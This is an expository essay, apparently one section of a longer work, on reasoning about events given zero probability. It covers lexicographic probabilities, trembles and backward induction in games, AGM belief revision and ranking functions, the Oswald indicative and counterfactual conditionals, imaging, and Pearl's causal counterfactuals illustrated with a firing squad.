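| Halpern | Lexicographic lists and nonstandard probabilities | Infinitely many possibilities | Every list has a nonstandard match, but not the reverse |

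An example that Halpern credits to Robert Stalnaker shows why Spohn needs countable additivity. Someone draws a natural number, with no number favoured. A Popper function can give each number probability 0, and also give each of any ten numbers probability 1/10 on the supposition that the number drawn is among those ten. No lexicographic list can do this. Some measure would have to be the first to give a finite set positive probability. It would have to give every number the same positive probability, and enough of these would add up to more than 1. Nonstandard probabilities avoid this problem because each number can have the same infinitesimal probability. Brickhill and Horsten later found lexicographic representations for one family of nonstandard probabilities, even though the degrees of smallness in that family can descend without end.

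The choice of conditioning events matters even with four possibilities, A, B, C and D. Suppose a reasoner conditions only on pairs and holds that:

- given A or C, C is twice as likely as A;
- given A or B, the two are equally likely;
- given B or D, B is twice as likely as D;
- given C or D, the two are equally likely.

No pair contains another, so these judgements satisfy the chain rule. But no single list could produce them, since together they would make C four times as likely as itself. A player with perfect recall can't end up with such judgements in a game, because each new piece of evidence narrows down the previous one.

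Lexicographic lists can also express preferences that conditional systems can't. Suppose player 2's second measure gives probability 2/3 to passing then taking and 1/3 to passing twice, and her third gives probability 1 to passing twice. Under the second measure, taking and passing are both worth 2. Under the third, passing is worth 4, which breaks the tie in its favour. A conditional system would include only q = 1/3 and leave her indifferent. For this reason Halpern disagrees with Vann McGee, who proved a correspondence between Popper functions and nonstandard probabilities and concluded that they "amount to the same thing". The correspondence ignores infinitesimal differences, which can decide a choice between bets.

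Ties aside, player 2 can use any of the methods because her game is finite and her evidence is nested. But the theorems only translate a value of q from one system to another, so she still needs another source for that value.

### Blaming a slip of the hand

One way to get q is to treat the surprising move as a mistake. Suppose players "tremble", so that each action has at least a tiny probability. Every node then has positive probability, so the ratio formula applies, and we can see what happens to the beliefs as the probability of a tremble goes to zero.

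David Kreps and Robert Wilson built this idea into sequential equilibrium in 1982. In *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, Milchtaich (2026) defines a sequential equilibrium as a strategy for each player together with beliefs at each information set, which is a set of nodes that the player to move can't tell apart. The strategies must be optimal from every information set onwards, given the beliefs. The beliefs must be "fully consistent", meaning that the strategies and beliefs together are the limit of a sequence in which every action has positive probability and all beliefs follow from the ratio formula.

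Suppose player 1 intends to take at both of his nodes, but passes by mistake with probability δ at the first and η at the last. If the mistakes are independent, then:

q = (δ × η) / δ = η.

As the trembles shrink, q goes to 0, so player 2 takes. But this depends on the mistakes being independent. If half of the things that could make player 1 pass at first would also make him pass later, q is 1/2 however small δ is. According to Halpern, Elon Kohlberg and Philip Reny showed in 1997 that sequential equilibrium can be characterised by independence conditions. Someone who thinks careless people tend to stay careless therefore has a reason to reject the conclusion that player 2 takes.

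The same definition gives a much less definite answer if we change the game slightly. Suppose player 1 writes his whole plan at the start and seals it in an envelope for a referee to carry out. The plans and payoffs are as before, and player 2 still sees only that he passed. But she is now uncertain about the past, because she doesn't know which plan he wrote. If he writes "pass then take" by mistake with probability δ and "pass twice" with probability kδ, then q = k/(1 + k), which can be anything between 0 and 1. Taking at once is part of a sequential equilibrium for player 1 as long as we choose a q of 1/3 or less.

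Milchtaich objects that players must justify their strategies by their beliefs, but need not justify their beliefs about an information set that play never reaches. His alternative, agnostic sequential equilibrium, requires each strategy to be optimal under every fully consistent belief. He proves that it is enough to check the beliefs that explain the surprise with no more departures from the expected strategies than necessary.

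In the envelope game, either of the two plans that begin with a pass would explain the surprise by itself. Player 2 must therefore consider both q = 0, where taking is best, and q = 1, where passing is best. No action is optimal under both, so the game has no agnostic sequential equilibrium. Milchtaich allows for this with a weaker solution, which may leave some choices open but can exclude a strategy only if it keeps another that does at least as well. If we leave out randomised plans, this solution can exclude only passing twice, since passing then taking never does worse, so it doesn't settle whether player 1 takes at once.

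Without the envelope, the agnostic method returns to backward induction. Player 2 knows exactly what has happened, and the simplest explanation is that player 1 departed from his strategy once and will now go back to it. So she expects him to take. The method is agnostic about past moves, but assumes that players will keep to their strategies in future. Milchtaich recognises that this can be unconvincing. In one of his examples, a player gives up a safe option to enter a second stage of the game, and his opponent may reasonably infer that he is aiming for more there than the equilibrium would give him.

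### Does the pass refute the reasoning that ruled it out?

Robert Aumann gave the best-known defence of backward induction in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995). He proved that if the players' rationality is common knowledge at the start of a game like this one, play follows the backward-induction path. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The theorem assumes what he calls substantive rationality, meaning that each player would choose rationally at all of their nodes, including those they know play won't reach.

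Critics reply that the argument undermines itself. To show that player 1 takes at once, we have to consider what player 2 would do if player 1 passed. But if he passed, their rationality would not be common knowledge, so we could no longer use it to predict her response.

Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, calls this objection unsound, and also gives a proof for centipede games that avoids it. The proof assumes only that players choose rationally at nodes that play actually reaches. Applied to our game, it runs as follows:

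1. Suppose play could reach the last node while rationality was common knowledge. Player 1 would take there. Player 2 would have known this when she passed, so she would have given up 2 for 1, which is not rational. So play never reaches the last node.
2. Suppose play could reach player 2's node. By step 1, she would take. Player 1 would have known this when he passed, so he would have given up 1 for 0. So play never reaches her node either.

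The timing of the knowledge matters. Aumann describes a model in which both players pass, even though everyone knows at the start that both are rational in a weaker sense, which judges their choices by what they knew before play began. At the start, player 2 can't tell whether player 1 plans to pass first and take later, or to take at once but pass later if play got that far. So she doesn't yet know that taking would be better at her node, although she would know it once he had passed.

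The 1998 proof is convincing about how the game will go, but it doesn't cover what player 2 should think if player 1 passes. In Aumann's framework, whatever the players know is true, so player 1 never passes when their rationality is common knowledge. A pass would therefore mean that their rationality wasn't common knowledge and that the theorem doesn't apply.

The economist Ken Binmore argued in 1987 that rational players need not follow backward induction after someone has departed from it, and he later described this claim as generally accepted. Reny argued that in many games rationality cannot be common knowledge at every node. Stalnaker, whose account of counterfactuals uses the closest possible world, took a similar view of games. In *Belief revision in games* (1998), he held that whether a choice is rational depends on both the player's beliefs and the player's policy for revising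 them after a surprise.

According to *Substantive rationality and backward induction* (Halpern, 2016), Aumann and Stalnaker disagree about how to interpret "if play were to reach this node". On Aumann's interpretation, player 2 would still have her current expectations about the rest of the game at her node, while on Stalnaker's she might have revised them. Halpern gives a formal model that captures this difference and in which Aumann's result and Stalnaker's opposite result are both true under suitable assumptions.

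Replacing knowledge with belief makes the critics' case stronger, because beliefs can be false. Suppose that:

- player 2 is certain that player 1 will take at once, because she thinks he expects her to take;
- if he passes, she will change her mind about him, set q at 1/2 and pass;
- player 1 knows how she would respond, so he passes, intending to take 3 at the end.

Both players pass, even though both are rational given their own beliefs. Each believes at the start that the other is rational, believes that the other believes it, and so on. *Belief Revision in Games of Perfect Information* (2004) also concludes, using a formal system, that true common belief in rationality before the game doesn't guarantee backward induction. Guaranteeing it requires an extra condition on the beliefs that players would hold after revising them.

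Weaker assumptions do support backward induction. Balkenborg and Winter (1994), in *A Necessary and Sufficient Epistemic Condition for Playing Backward Induction*, show that players need to know only that everyone is rational at later nodes. Player 2 may think player 1's pass was foolish, as long as she is sure he won't be foolish again. Perea (2004), in *Minimal Belief Revision leads to Backward Induction*, instead has players keep their belief in the opponent's rationality and change their beliefs about what the opponent wants as little as possible. Player 2 might conclude that player 1 would rather have her take on her turn than take at once himself. This would explain his pass, and he would still prefer 3 to 2 at the end.

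Binmore has since come somewhat closer to Aumann's view. He argues in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012) that Aumann's claim can be justified if we reinterpret "knowledge" suitably. Both sides can then accept the theorem, but the reinterpretation doesn't settle which of her beliefs player 2 should drop.

### What to give up last

Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002) proposed a rule, called strong belief, for what a player still believes after her opponent makes a move she was certain would not come. A player strongly believes something if she gives it probability 1 at the start and at every later point where the moves so far are compatible with it.

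Suppose player 2 strongly believes that player 1 is rational. Player 1's pass doesn't contradict this, because he may have thought that she would pass too. If he gave that a probability of r, he expected 3r from passing then taking. If r is above 1/3, this is more than the 1 he would get by taking immediately. Passing twice can't be rational, since he would be choosing 2 over 3 at the end, so his only rational plan that begins with a pass is to pass then take. She therefore sets q, her probability that he passes again, to 0, and takes. The player who set q at 1/2 violated strong belief, because she stopped believing he was rational when she could have kept believing it.

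If player 1 expects her to reason this way, he takes at once. Battigalli and Siniscalchi show that assumptions of this kind lead to the backward-induction outcome in games with perfect information, leaving aside special cases such as tied payoffs. Player 2 concludes from the pass that player 1 misjudged her and predicts his next move from that, whereas under the assumption of independent trembles she would treat the pass as a slip with no bearing on his next move.

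This rests on what Pierpaolo Battigalli calls the best rationalization principle, under which a player, after any surprise, credits the others with the highest degree of strategic sophistication that their moves so far allow. Player 2 starts out believing that player 1 is rational and that he correctly predicts what she will do. When he passes, she still believes he is rational but no longer believes he predicts her correctly.

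One gap remains. With ordinary probabilities, she now gives passing twice probability 0, so it could surprise her in turn. A cautious player would rule out nothing. De Vito combines caution with strong belief by using conditional systems whose probabilities can be infinitesimal. In his version, a player who believes an event treats every strategy in it as infinitely more likely than everything outside it, for as long as the evidence allows. In our game, the reasoning goes through four stages:

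1. Player 1 thinks that both of player 2's actions are possible. Passing twice is never his best plan, so drop it.
2. Player 2 treats each of his two remaining plans as infinitely more likely than passing twice. At her node q is therefore infinitesimal, and she takes.
3. Player 1 treats her taking as infinitely more likely than her passing, so he takes at once.
4. Player 2 now treats his taking at once as infinitely more likely than his other plans, and still treats passing then taking as infinitely more likely than passing twice.

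Probabilities of 1 − ε − ε², ε and ε² have this order. We chose them arbitrarily earlier, but here the order follows from the payoffs, caution and the best rationalization principle. De Vito proves that the procedure always keeps the same strategies as a simpler one, which repeatedly deletes weakly dominated strategies. A strategy is weakly dominated if some alternative, possibly a randomised one, never does worse and sometimes does better.

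This gives player 2 a usable answer that another person could derive from the same inputs. The principle is open to dispute, because if player 1 is a child or a faulty program, his pass may be better evidence of confusion than of a clever plan that failed. The method also needs someone whose aims are known. The machine that is certain its designer switched it on could apply the method only if it knew what the designer wanted. Even then, it would be working out what to believe if it learned that the designer had left the switch alone, but its question was what would have happened if the designer had done so.

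## If Oswald had not shot Kennedy: revising beliefs and supposing otherwise

Learning that something happened and supposing that it had happened can lead to opposite conclusions, as Ernest Adams's pair of sentences about Oswald shows. Most people accept the indicative "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did" but doubt the counterfactual "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have" (wording from Khoo's *On Indicative and Subjunctive Conditionals*, 2015). Both antecedents contradict the same certainty, that Oswald shot Kennedy, so a method that derives a single answer from only the reasoner's beliefs and the supposed event must get one of the two sentences wrong.

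We assess the indicative "If Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, someone else did" by keeping the evidence that somebody shot Kennedy and inferring that there was another gunman. Theories of belief revision were designed for conditionals of this kind. For the counterfactual "If Oswald had not shot Kennedy, someone else would have", we consider the situation just before the shooting and ask what the other people in Dallas would have done.

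### Giving up as little as possible

Most work on belief revision starts from the AGM model, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, the model represents a reasoner's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that contains all its own logical consequences. Expanding K by a sentence p, written K + p, means adding p and drawing the consequences. If K already contains not-p, the result is explosion. Revising K by p, written K * p, also adds p but drops other beliefs where necessary. Revision must satisfy six basic postulates:

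1. Closure: K * p contains all its own logical consequences.
2. Success: K * p contains p.
3. Inclusion: K * p contains nothing that is not in K + p.
4. Vacuity: if K does not contain not-p, then K * p is simply K + p.
5. Consistency: K * p is consistent if p is.
6. Extensionality: logically equivalent sentences lead to the same revision.

Two supplementary postulates cover conjunctions. Together they require that revising by "p and q" gives the same result as revising by p and then adding q, provided that q is compatible with K * p.

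These rules prevent explosion, but they allow very destructive revisions. For example, a reasoner could respond to any surprise by believing only the surprising sentence and its consequences. A detective who followed this policy and learned that Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy would no longer believe that anybody had shot him.

In 1988, Adam Grove modelled belief revision with nested spheres of possible worlds. The innermost sphere contains the worlds that fit everything the reasoner believes, and each larger sphere adds worlds that she finds less plausible. To revise by p, she finds the smallest sphere that contains any p-worlds and believes whatever is true in all the p-worlds in that sphere. Grove proved that this method is equivalent to satisfying all eight postulates. Lewis's similar rings of worlds are centred on the actual world rather than on the reasoner's beliefs.

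The forgetful detective has only one sphere outside the innermost one, and it contains every world. A more sensible detective puts the worlds with another gunman in a smaller sphere than the worlds with no shooting. When she learns that Oswald didn't do it, she concludes that someone else did.

The spheres depend on more than what a person believes. In an example from the encyclopedia, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, while Bob expects her to vote with her party. If they learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects her to vote for it and Bob no longer does. Similarly, someone who saw film of the shooting will still believe Kennedy was shot if Oswald turns out to be innocent, but someone who had only read that Oswald shot Kennedy might not.

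### Counting degrees of disbelief

Wolfgang Spohn replaced the spheres with numbers in 1988. *New foundations for counterfactuals* (Huber 2014) defines a ranking function as one that gives each proposition a whole number or infinity as its degree of disbelief. In a finite example, we can rank the worlds first, giving at least one of them rank 0, which means that the reasoner doesn't disbelieve it. The rank of a proposition is the lowest rank of any world where it is true, and a contradiction has infinite rank. A reasoner believes a proposition if its negation has a rank above 0.

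Conditional ranks come from subtraction:

rank(B given A) = rank(A and B) − rank(A), provided that rank(A) is finite.

This resembles the ratio formula, but it still works when the reasoner believes that A is false. Suppose a detective gives rank 0 to the possibility that Oswald shot Kennedy, 5 to the possibility that someone else did, and 20 to the possibility that nobody did. The rank of "Oswald didn't do it" is then 5, the lower of the ranks for the other two possibilities.

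| | Oswald did it | Someone else did | Nobody did |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Given that Oswald didn't | infinite | 5 − 5 = 0 | 20 − 5 = 15 |

After revising her beliefs, she disbelieves "nobody shot Kennedy" to degree 15, so she believes that someone other than Oswald shot him. She still believes that Kennedy was killed, because another killer was much less implausible to her than no shooting. The ranks order the possibilities much as a lexicographic probability system does, but they also measure how far apart the possibilities are.

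Huber defines the rank of a proposition as the number of independent, minimally reliable sources that would have to assert it before the reasoner stopped disbelieving it. So five such sources would make this detective stop disbelieving that someone else shot Kennedy. These sources are an idealisation, since real witnesses often talk to each other and some are more reliable than others. But Huber uses the definition to prove that a reasoner's beliefs will remain consistent and logically closed through every update if and only if her degrees of disbelief obey Spohn's rules.

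The distances matter when evidence arrives in stages. The AGM postulates govern a single revision and don't specify which spheres should surround the new beliefs, but Spohn's rules do. Suppose a witness clears Oswald, and the detective now disbelieves in his guilt to degree 3. The ranks become 3, 0 and 15. If she then learns that the witness lied, and disbelieves in Oswald's innocence to degree 2, the ranks become 0, 2 and 17. She believes again that Oswald did it, which Bayesian conditioning would not have allowed once his guilt had probability 0.

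The old problem returns when A has infinite rank. Huber's definition then gives every consistent proposition rank 0 given A, so someone who supposes A is left believing only logical truths. A ranking function therefore treats all such antecedents alike, just as a Popper function treats all abnormal events alike.

### Antecedents that no ordinary evidence could establish

In *Ordinal Conditional Functions for Nearly Counterfactual Revision* (2016), Hunter distinguishes between infinite ranks by using ordinals, which extend the whole numbers. The first infinite ordinal, ω, is larger than every whole number, and ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on come after it.

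In Hunter's example, a dog's owner gives rank 10 to the dog being overweight and rank ω to it being able to fly. Each report that the dog is overweight counts against the alternative by 2, so five reports produce a tie and a sixth convinces the owner. But no finite number of reports of that strength could convince the owner that the dog can fly. Hunter calls such a claim nearly counterfactual, because the owner could still come to believe it on a stronger kind of evidence.

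The owner can still learn something about flying dogs. Suppose that flying with solid bones has rank ω and flying with hollow bones has rank ω + 1. The owner hears that if the dog can fly, it has hollow bones. Hunter's rule swaps the two ranks and changes nothing among the possibilities where the dog can't fly. Hunter proves that if the owner later gets strong enough evidence that the dog can fly, the owner will also believe that it has hollow bones.

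One drawback is that the order of the evidence matters, because ordinal addition depends on order. For example, 1 + ω equals ω, but ω + 1 is larger than ω. Ordinal subtraction is also not always defined, so Hunter has to replace the usual ranking rules with his own.

This could help the machine that is certain its designer switched it on. It could give rank ω to the possibility that a colleague did it and ω + 30 to the possibility that nobody did. It would then have a definite answer, even though no number of ordinary log entries could overturn its certainty. But the answer would be that a colleague did it, which is the answer to the indicative conditional.

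### Are conditionals beliefs?

Frank Ramsey, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, wrote that two people who are in doubt about p argue about "if p, then q" by adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge. Belief revision extends this to people who already disbelieve p. According to the Ramsey test, a reasoner with beliefs K accepts "if p, then q" exactly when q belongs to K * p, the beliefs that result from revising K by p. Logicians still use the test. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) uses it to study what a reasoner believes after conditioning, given a rule for turning credences into beliefs.

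The test is suited to indicatives. The detective passes it for "if Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did". Philosophers sometimes also apply it to "if p were the case, q would be the case". But then it would make her accept that someone else would have shot Kennedy if Oswald hadn't, even though she may be sure that Oswald acted alone.

Gärdenfors proved in 1986 that the test conflicts with the AGM postulates, even for indicatives, if conditionals belong to K along with ordinary facts. The test makes revision monotone, so anyone who believes more before a revision also believes more after it. Suppose that H contains everything in K, and that q is in K * p. By the test, "if p, then q" is in K, so it is also in H. By the test again, q is in H * p.

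To see the conflict, imagine three detectives who start with the same beliefs. They agree that exactly one of three things happened: Oswald shot Kennedy, someone else did, or nobody did.

- Ann learns only that somebody shot Kennedy. If she then learned that Oswald didn't, Vacuity would tell her simply to add this to her beliefs, and she would conclude that someone else did.
- Ben learns only that nobody other than Oswald shot Kennedy. If he then learned that Oswald didn't, he would conclude that nobody did.
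- Cara learns that Oswald shot Kennedy. This implies what Ann learned and what Ben learned, so Cara believes everything that either of them believes.

By the Ramsey test, Cara's beliefs therefore include both "if Oswald didn't, someone else did" and "if Oswald didn't, nobody did". If she learned that Oswald didn't, she would have to believe both that someone else shot Kennedy and that nobody did, which violates Consistency. Friedman and Halpern note in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* that the inconsistency arises as long as the language has at least three mutually exclusive sentences, each of them consistent.

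The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several responses. Hans Rott proposed giving up the Ramsey test. Isaac Levi kept it as a standard for when to accept a conditional, but denied that accepted conditionals belong in the belief set. *On the Ramsey Test without Triviality* (2010) classifies the possible responses and develops one in which conditionals don't describe anything and only play a role in inference.

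Levi's response fits the detectives well. Ann's conditional reflects how she would revise her beliefs, given how little she knows. Cara knows more and has no reason to adopt both Ann's revision policy and Ben's. If Cara's ranks are 0, 5 and 20, she would conclude that someone else did it. The ranks represent this without any conditional in K.

An example from the encyclopedia also suggests that conditionals are not ordinary information. A hotel guest believes that the man in the next room is deaf, then gives up that belief. The guest now accepts "if I practise the trumpet in the middle of the night, I will keep him awake", despite having only lost a belief. According to the encyclopedia, no AGM-style theory is generally recognised as dealing adequately with conditionals.

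In 1975, William Harper tried to use probabilities to connect belief revision with counterfactuals. He used Popper functions and a constraint on the probabilities of conditionals to let a Bayesian reasoner take back evidence she had accepted. He also used them to interpret Lewis's theory of counterfactuals in terms of rational belief. But Stalnaker found serious difficulties with one of the constructions, and Harper acknowledged them in a note added in proof. *Uncertainty measures* (Cuzzolin 2021) still lists the approach among attempts to generalise Bayesian reasoning.

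The Oswald pair raises a further difficulty for any such project, because a single Popper function can't give the right probabilities for both the indicative and the counterfactual.

### Moving each world's probability

Suppose you know that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If someone tells you that there is a book, you conclude that there is no magazine. If someone tells you instead that a friend has just put a book there, you shouldn't draw that conclusion. Belief revision theorists call the second kind of change updating. We can think of it as changing each possibility separately. If there was a book on the table, there still is, and if there was a magazine, there is now a book as well.

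Imaging does the same with probabilities. Lewis introduced it in 1976, after proving that the probability of a conditional can't in general equal the conditional probability. Imaging on A moves the probability of each world where A is false to the closest world where A is true. Lewis showed that, on Stalnaker's account of conditionals, the probability of "if A were so, C would be so" is the probability of C after imaging on A.

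Suppose a detective is certain that Oswald shot Kennedy. She assigns a probability of 0.9 to the possibility that he acted alone and 0.1 to a plot in which a second gunman would have shot Kennedy if Oswald hadn't.

| World | Probability before | Closest world where Oswald doesn't shoot |
|---|---|---|
| Oswald shoots, alone | 0.9 | nobody shoots Kennedy |
| Oswald shoots, with a second gunman ready | 0.1 | the second gunman shoots Kennedy |

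After imaging, "nobody shoots Kennedy" has probability 0.9 and "someone else shoots Kennedy" has probability 0.1. The ratio formula would have given 0/0, and belief revision would have led her to conclude that someone else shot him. Under imaging, the probability that someone else would have shot Kennedy equals her credence that someone else was ready to, which seems right.

Flaminio, Godo and Rosella (2025), in *Conditionals Based on Selection Functions, Modal Operators and Probabilities*, give a more general form. A selection function picks out a set of closest A-worlds for each world v, and there may be more than one. A distribution function then says what share of v's probability each of them receives. The new probability of a world w is:

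P_A(w) = the sum, over all worlds v, of P(v) × (the share of v's probability that goes to w).

The shares from each world add up to 1. Flaminio and colleagues assume that every world starts with a positive probability, but the formula never divides by P(A), so it also works when P(A) = 0.

Ordinary conditioning is a special case. It divides the probability of the not-A worlds among the A-worlds in proportion to the probability each A-world already has. If the A-worlds all have probability 0, these proportions are undefined. Imaging avoids the problem because it bases the shares on something other than the A-worlds' existing probabilities.

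In Lewis's version, the probability of a conditional equals the probability of its consequent after imaging, but the two can differ when a world has several closest worlds. Suppose the second gunman would have hit Kennedy only half the time. The plot world then has two closest worlds, and if we divide its probability evenly between them, "someone else shoots Kennedy" has probability 0.05 after imaging. But the conditional "if Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have" isn't true in the plot world, because someone else shoots Kennedy in only one of the two closest worlds. The conditional therefore has probability 0. Flaminio and colleagues prove that the conditional's probability is never higher than the imaged probability, and that the two always agree only if each world has exactly one closest A-world.

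Stalnaker and Lewis disagreed about cases like this. Bizet was French and Verdi was Italian. Lewis held that "If they had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian" and "If they had been compatriots, Verdi would have been French" are both false, while Stalnaker held that neither is true or false.

Imaging requires a choice of which worlds are closest, and the answer can depend entirely on that choice. We took the world closest to "Oswald shoots, alone" to be one where nobody shoots Kennedy. But a world where a stranger fires at the same moment is in some ways more like ours, since it has the same funeral and the same next president. If we counted that world as the closest, imaging would make it certain that someone else would have shot Kennedy.

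### Where the ranking comes from

Huber uses ranking functions for counterfactuals too. Here the ranks measure how far away a possibility is, regardless of what anybody believes. "If A were so, C would be so" is true if C holds in all the A-worlds with the lowest rank.

He connects these distances to belief through what he calls the Royal Rule, which he models on Lewis's Principal Principle. According to Lewis's principle, someone who knows only that an event has a chance of 0.3 should give it credence 0.3. According to the Royal Rule, someone who knows only that the closest A-worlds are at distance n should disbelieve A to degree n. The word "only" matters because someone who is certain that Bizet was French should keep believing it, whatever she learns about what would have been true if he and Verdi had been compatriots.

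This restriction suggests a way to get both answers about Oswald. Suppose the top row of this table gives the distances, and a reasoner who knows nothing else adopts them as her degrees of disbelief. She then learns that somebody shot Kennedy, and her degree of disbelief that nobody did becomes 20.

| | Oswald shoots Kennedy | Someone else does | Nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the news | 1 | 6 | 0 |
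| After the news | 0 | 5 | 20 |

Before the news, the reasoner's lowest-ranked possibility in which Oswald does not shoot Kennedy is that nobody does, and she uses this ranking to evaluate the counterfactual. After the news, her ranks match our first detective's, and the lowest-ranked such possibility is that someone else did. So she can accept the indicative "If Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, someone else did" and reject the counterfactual "If Oswald had not shot Kennedy, someone else would have", as long as she remembers her ranking from before the news. Edgington's treatment of the untossed die also uses earlier chances.

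One drawback of Huber's approach is that, like Leitgeb's, it gives up weak centering. In the table, the world at distance 0 isn't the actual one. Kennedy drove through Dallas in all three possibilities, so "if Kennedy drove through Dallas, nobody would shoot him" is true on these distances, even though he did drive through and somebody shot him. Huber argues that the Royal Rule would be trivial if weak centering held, because learning that A was at any distance above 0 would then prove that A was false, and a reasoner would have to disbelieve A to an infinite degree.

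Huber's semantics also doesn't allow one counterfactual inside another, as in "if Oswald had missed, then if he had fired again, he would have hit". The distances apply to possibilities described by ordinary facts, and on his view a counterfactual isn't an ordinary fact. Two people could therefore agree about everything that has ever happened and still disagree about Bizet and Verdi. Huber thinks only one of them could be right, but he treats distance as a primitive notion. He also leaves the justification of the Royal Rule to later work.

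Lewis proposed using the counterfactuals we already accept to work out which worlds are similar. Huber (2014), in *What Should I Believe About What Would Have Been the Case?*, objects that if this were part of the analysis, no evidence could test a counterfactual. The analysis would also fail the fourth test of a usable answer, since we would need to know what would have happened if Oswald hadn't fired before we could work out the distances between worlds.

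Huber wants evidence about distances to work like evidence about chances. Just as how often a coin lands heads is evidence about its chance of heads, he takes the most common outcome in a sample as evidence about which possibility is closest. This could work for machines that designers have left switched off, if there are enough of them, but it is hard to see what the sample would be in the Kennedy case.

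James Woodward's more direct proposal is to bring about what the antecedent describes and see what follows. Nobody can do that for Dallas in 1963, but if we can model how each person's actions depended on everyone else's, we can make the change in the model instead.

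## A rifleman who holds his fire: changing a causal model that rules the change out

A court orders an execution, the captain signals, riflemen A and B both fire, and the prisoner dies. In *Reasoning with cause and effect*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2011) draws this story as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Would the prisoner have lived if A had not fired? *11.5 Counterfactual Reasoning*, part of artint.info's online AI textbook, mentions that one reason for using a firing squad is that each shooter can think the prisoner would have died anyway.

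To check the shooter's reasoning, we can write a structural causal model, which is a set of equations that give the value of each variable in terms of its causes. Each variable is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

- C = U (the captain signals if the court gives the order)
- A = C (rifleman A fires if the captain signals)
- B = C (so does rifleman B)
- D = A or B (the prisoner dies if either rifleman fires)

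U, the court's order, is a background variable, meaning it has no equation of its own. The equations run in only one direction, so the signal depends on the order but not vice versa.

Suppose we know that the court gave the order. Then U = 1, and the equations make C, A, B and D all equal to 1. If we add "A did not fire", we get a contradiction, because A = C = U = 1. A contradiction implies everything (the principle of explosion), so it follows both that the prisoner lived and that he died. We can't use conditional probability either, because A = 0 has probability 0.

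An intervention replaces A's own equation with A = 0 and leaves the other equations unchanged. Pearl (2017), in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, calls this "mini-surgery". The order still leads to the signal (C = 1), so the other rifleman fires (B = 1). Then D = (0 or 1) = 1, and the prisoner still dies. If we set both A and B to 0, or set C to 0, he lives.

The contradiction is gone because we removed the equation that produced it. The same method helps with Goodman's match. We still assume that oxygen is present and the match is dry, since neither depends on striking it, and use the equations to recompute whether it lights.

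### Abduction, action and prediction

Often we know how things turned out but not what caused them. Pearl's procedure for such cases, which *Counterfactual quantum measurements* (2026) restates, has three steps:

1. Abduction: use the evidence to update the probabilities of the background variables.
2. Action: replace the equation for the antecedent with a set value.
3. Prediction: use the changed equations and the updated probabilities to find the probability of the consequent.

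Suppose the court gives the order with probability p. Rifleman A is nervous with probability q, independently of the order, and if he is nervous he fires even without a signal. We write W = 1 if he is nervous, and his equation becomes A = C or W. We learn that the prisoner is dead. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.1, the possibilities are:

| Order? | A nervous? | Probability at first | What happened | Probability given the death | If A had not fired |
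|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.07 | dies | 0.096 | dies |
| yes | no | 0.63 | dies | 0.863 | dies |
| no | yes | 0.03 | dies | 0.041 | lives |
| no | no | 0.27 | lives | 0 | lives |

Abduction removes the bottom row and divides the other probabilities by their total, 0.73. Action sets A to 0. The prisoner's fate then depends only on B, who fires if and only if the court gave the order. So the probability that the prisoner would have lived is:

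q(1 − p) / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)) = 0.03 / 0.73, or about 0.04.

The answer changes if we ask a slightly different question. If we stop A from firing before we know anything about the outcome, the prisoner lives with probability 1 − p, or 0.3. If we merely learn that A didn't fire, we can infer that there was no order, so the prisoner is certainly alive. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (2025) describes Pearl's "ladder" of causation, which arranges such questions with association at the bottom, interventions in the middle and counterfactuals at the top.

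The ratio formula can't replace the three steps here. If we condition on both "the prisoner died" and "A did not fire", we get 0/0, because in this model nobody dies unless A fires.

### Null antecedents and null evidence

The action step does not use the antecedent's probability, so an antecedent with probability 0 causes no trouble there. But abduction uses ordinary conditioning, so the evidence must have positive probability. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) includes this condition explicitly in its formal definition.

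Suppose a witness reports that B fired and A didn't. In our model, B fires only on a signal, and a signal always makes A fire too. The report therefore has probability 0, so abduction gives 0/0. A lexicographic list of probabilities for U and W wouldn't help, because no values of U and W fit the report. We would have to change the equations, perhaps by allowing a rifle to jam.

It would be different if we had set p to 1 and then found the prisoner alive. That observation would also have probability 0, but it is consistent with there being no order and A being calm, so the next measure in a lexicographic list could take over.

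The machine that is certain its designer switched it on gives probability zero to the antecedent that the designer did not. Its evidence does not have probability zero, though, because its log is just what a sensible model would predict. The machine can therefore replace the equation for the designer's act and work out what the night shift would have done.

It does need the equations, though. Pearl also gives a formula for predicting the effects of an intervention from observed probabilities, without knowing the equations in full. In this formula, x is the act, z is everything that doesn't depend on it, and y is everything that might:

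P(x, y, z after setting X to x) = P(x, y, z) / P(x given z).

The formula, which Pearl shows matches a form of imaging, gives 0/0 if A never holds his fire after a signal, because P(x given z) is then 0. We got an answer for the original squad only because the equation D = A or B covers a case that never arises there, in which B fires alone. Relying on the equation for that case comes close to presupposing the answer, but we can support the equation with what we know about bullets, whatever happened at this execution. In the machine example, we would similarly need evidence of what the night shift does with idle machines.

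### Does every chance have a hidden cause?

In the firing squad model, only the background variables are uncertain, and the equations are deterministic. Pearl assumes that we can always put a model into this form by adding enough background variables. The statistician Philip Dawid has objected since 2000 that many of these variables would correspond to nothing real, and that counterfactuals which depend on them are meaningless.

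The dispute can make a large difference to the answer. Suppose that half of the patients who take a pill recover, and so do half of those who don't. One patient took it and recovered. Would she have recovered without it? At least two sorts of background variable fit the figures:

- Half of the patients recover only with the pill, and the other half only without it. Then she would not have recovered.
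- Half of the patients recover whatever they do, and the other half never recover. Then she would have recovered.

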